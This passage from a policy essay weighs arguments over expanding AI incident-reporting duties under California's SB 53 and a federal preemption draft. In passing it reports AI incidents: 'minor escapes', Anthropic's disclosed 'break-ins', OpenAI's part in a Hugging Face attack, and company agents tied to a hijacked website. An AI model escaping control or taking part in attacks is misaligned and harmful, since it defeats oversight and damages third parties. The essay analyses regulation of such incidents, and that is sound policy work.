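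The people who would write the extra reports are often the people who run the tests, so filling in forms for three states takes safety researchers away from trying to make the model fail. Large companies can hire more staff, but a start-up that has just crossed the revenue threshold may not be able to find them. Details that seem essential this year may be irrelevant next year, after companies and their lawyers have built departments to supply them.

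Companies also write more candidly when an unflattering sentence won't be used as evidence in a penalty case. OpenAI's system cards contain far more than SB 53 requires, and Anthropic published its three break-ins although Cal OES has never claimed that it had to. If legislators make every voluntary disclosure mandatory, company lawyers will edit all of it, and officials may get longer reports that contain less information.

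Finally, legislators can expand a narrow law later. Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". A state that starts with a few duties can see which reports prove useful before adding more. Removing a useless duty is much harder once agencies and consultants depend on it. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 and doesn't regret it, argues that the federal government is the better regulator.

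The points about attention and secrecy are strong reasons not to require a full report of every minor escape. They are much weaker reasons to reject a standard format, which would make the same number of reports quicker to read. The argument from candour is weaker than it looks, because companies do volunteer bad news but officials can't rely on it. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim had announced it, and Reuters, not OpenAI, connected the company's agents to the hijacked German website.

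The argument for growing gradually also depends on somebody learning from the first reports. California's annual report will cover only the incidents that fitted the definition, so legislators can't learn from it whether the definition is too narrow.

In June 2026 U.S. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft that would require leading developers to undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a report that was 30 days late could cost a company $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. The draft would also override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois for three years. Developers would then have one set of rules, stricter in some respects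 than any of the three states' laws, and the two new people at Cal OES would probably have very few reports to read.
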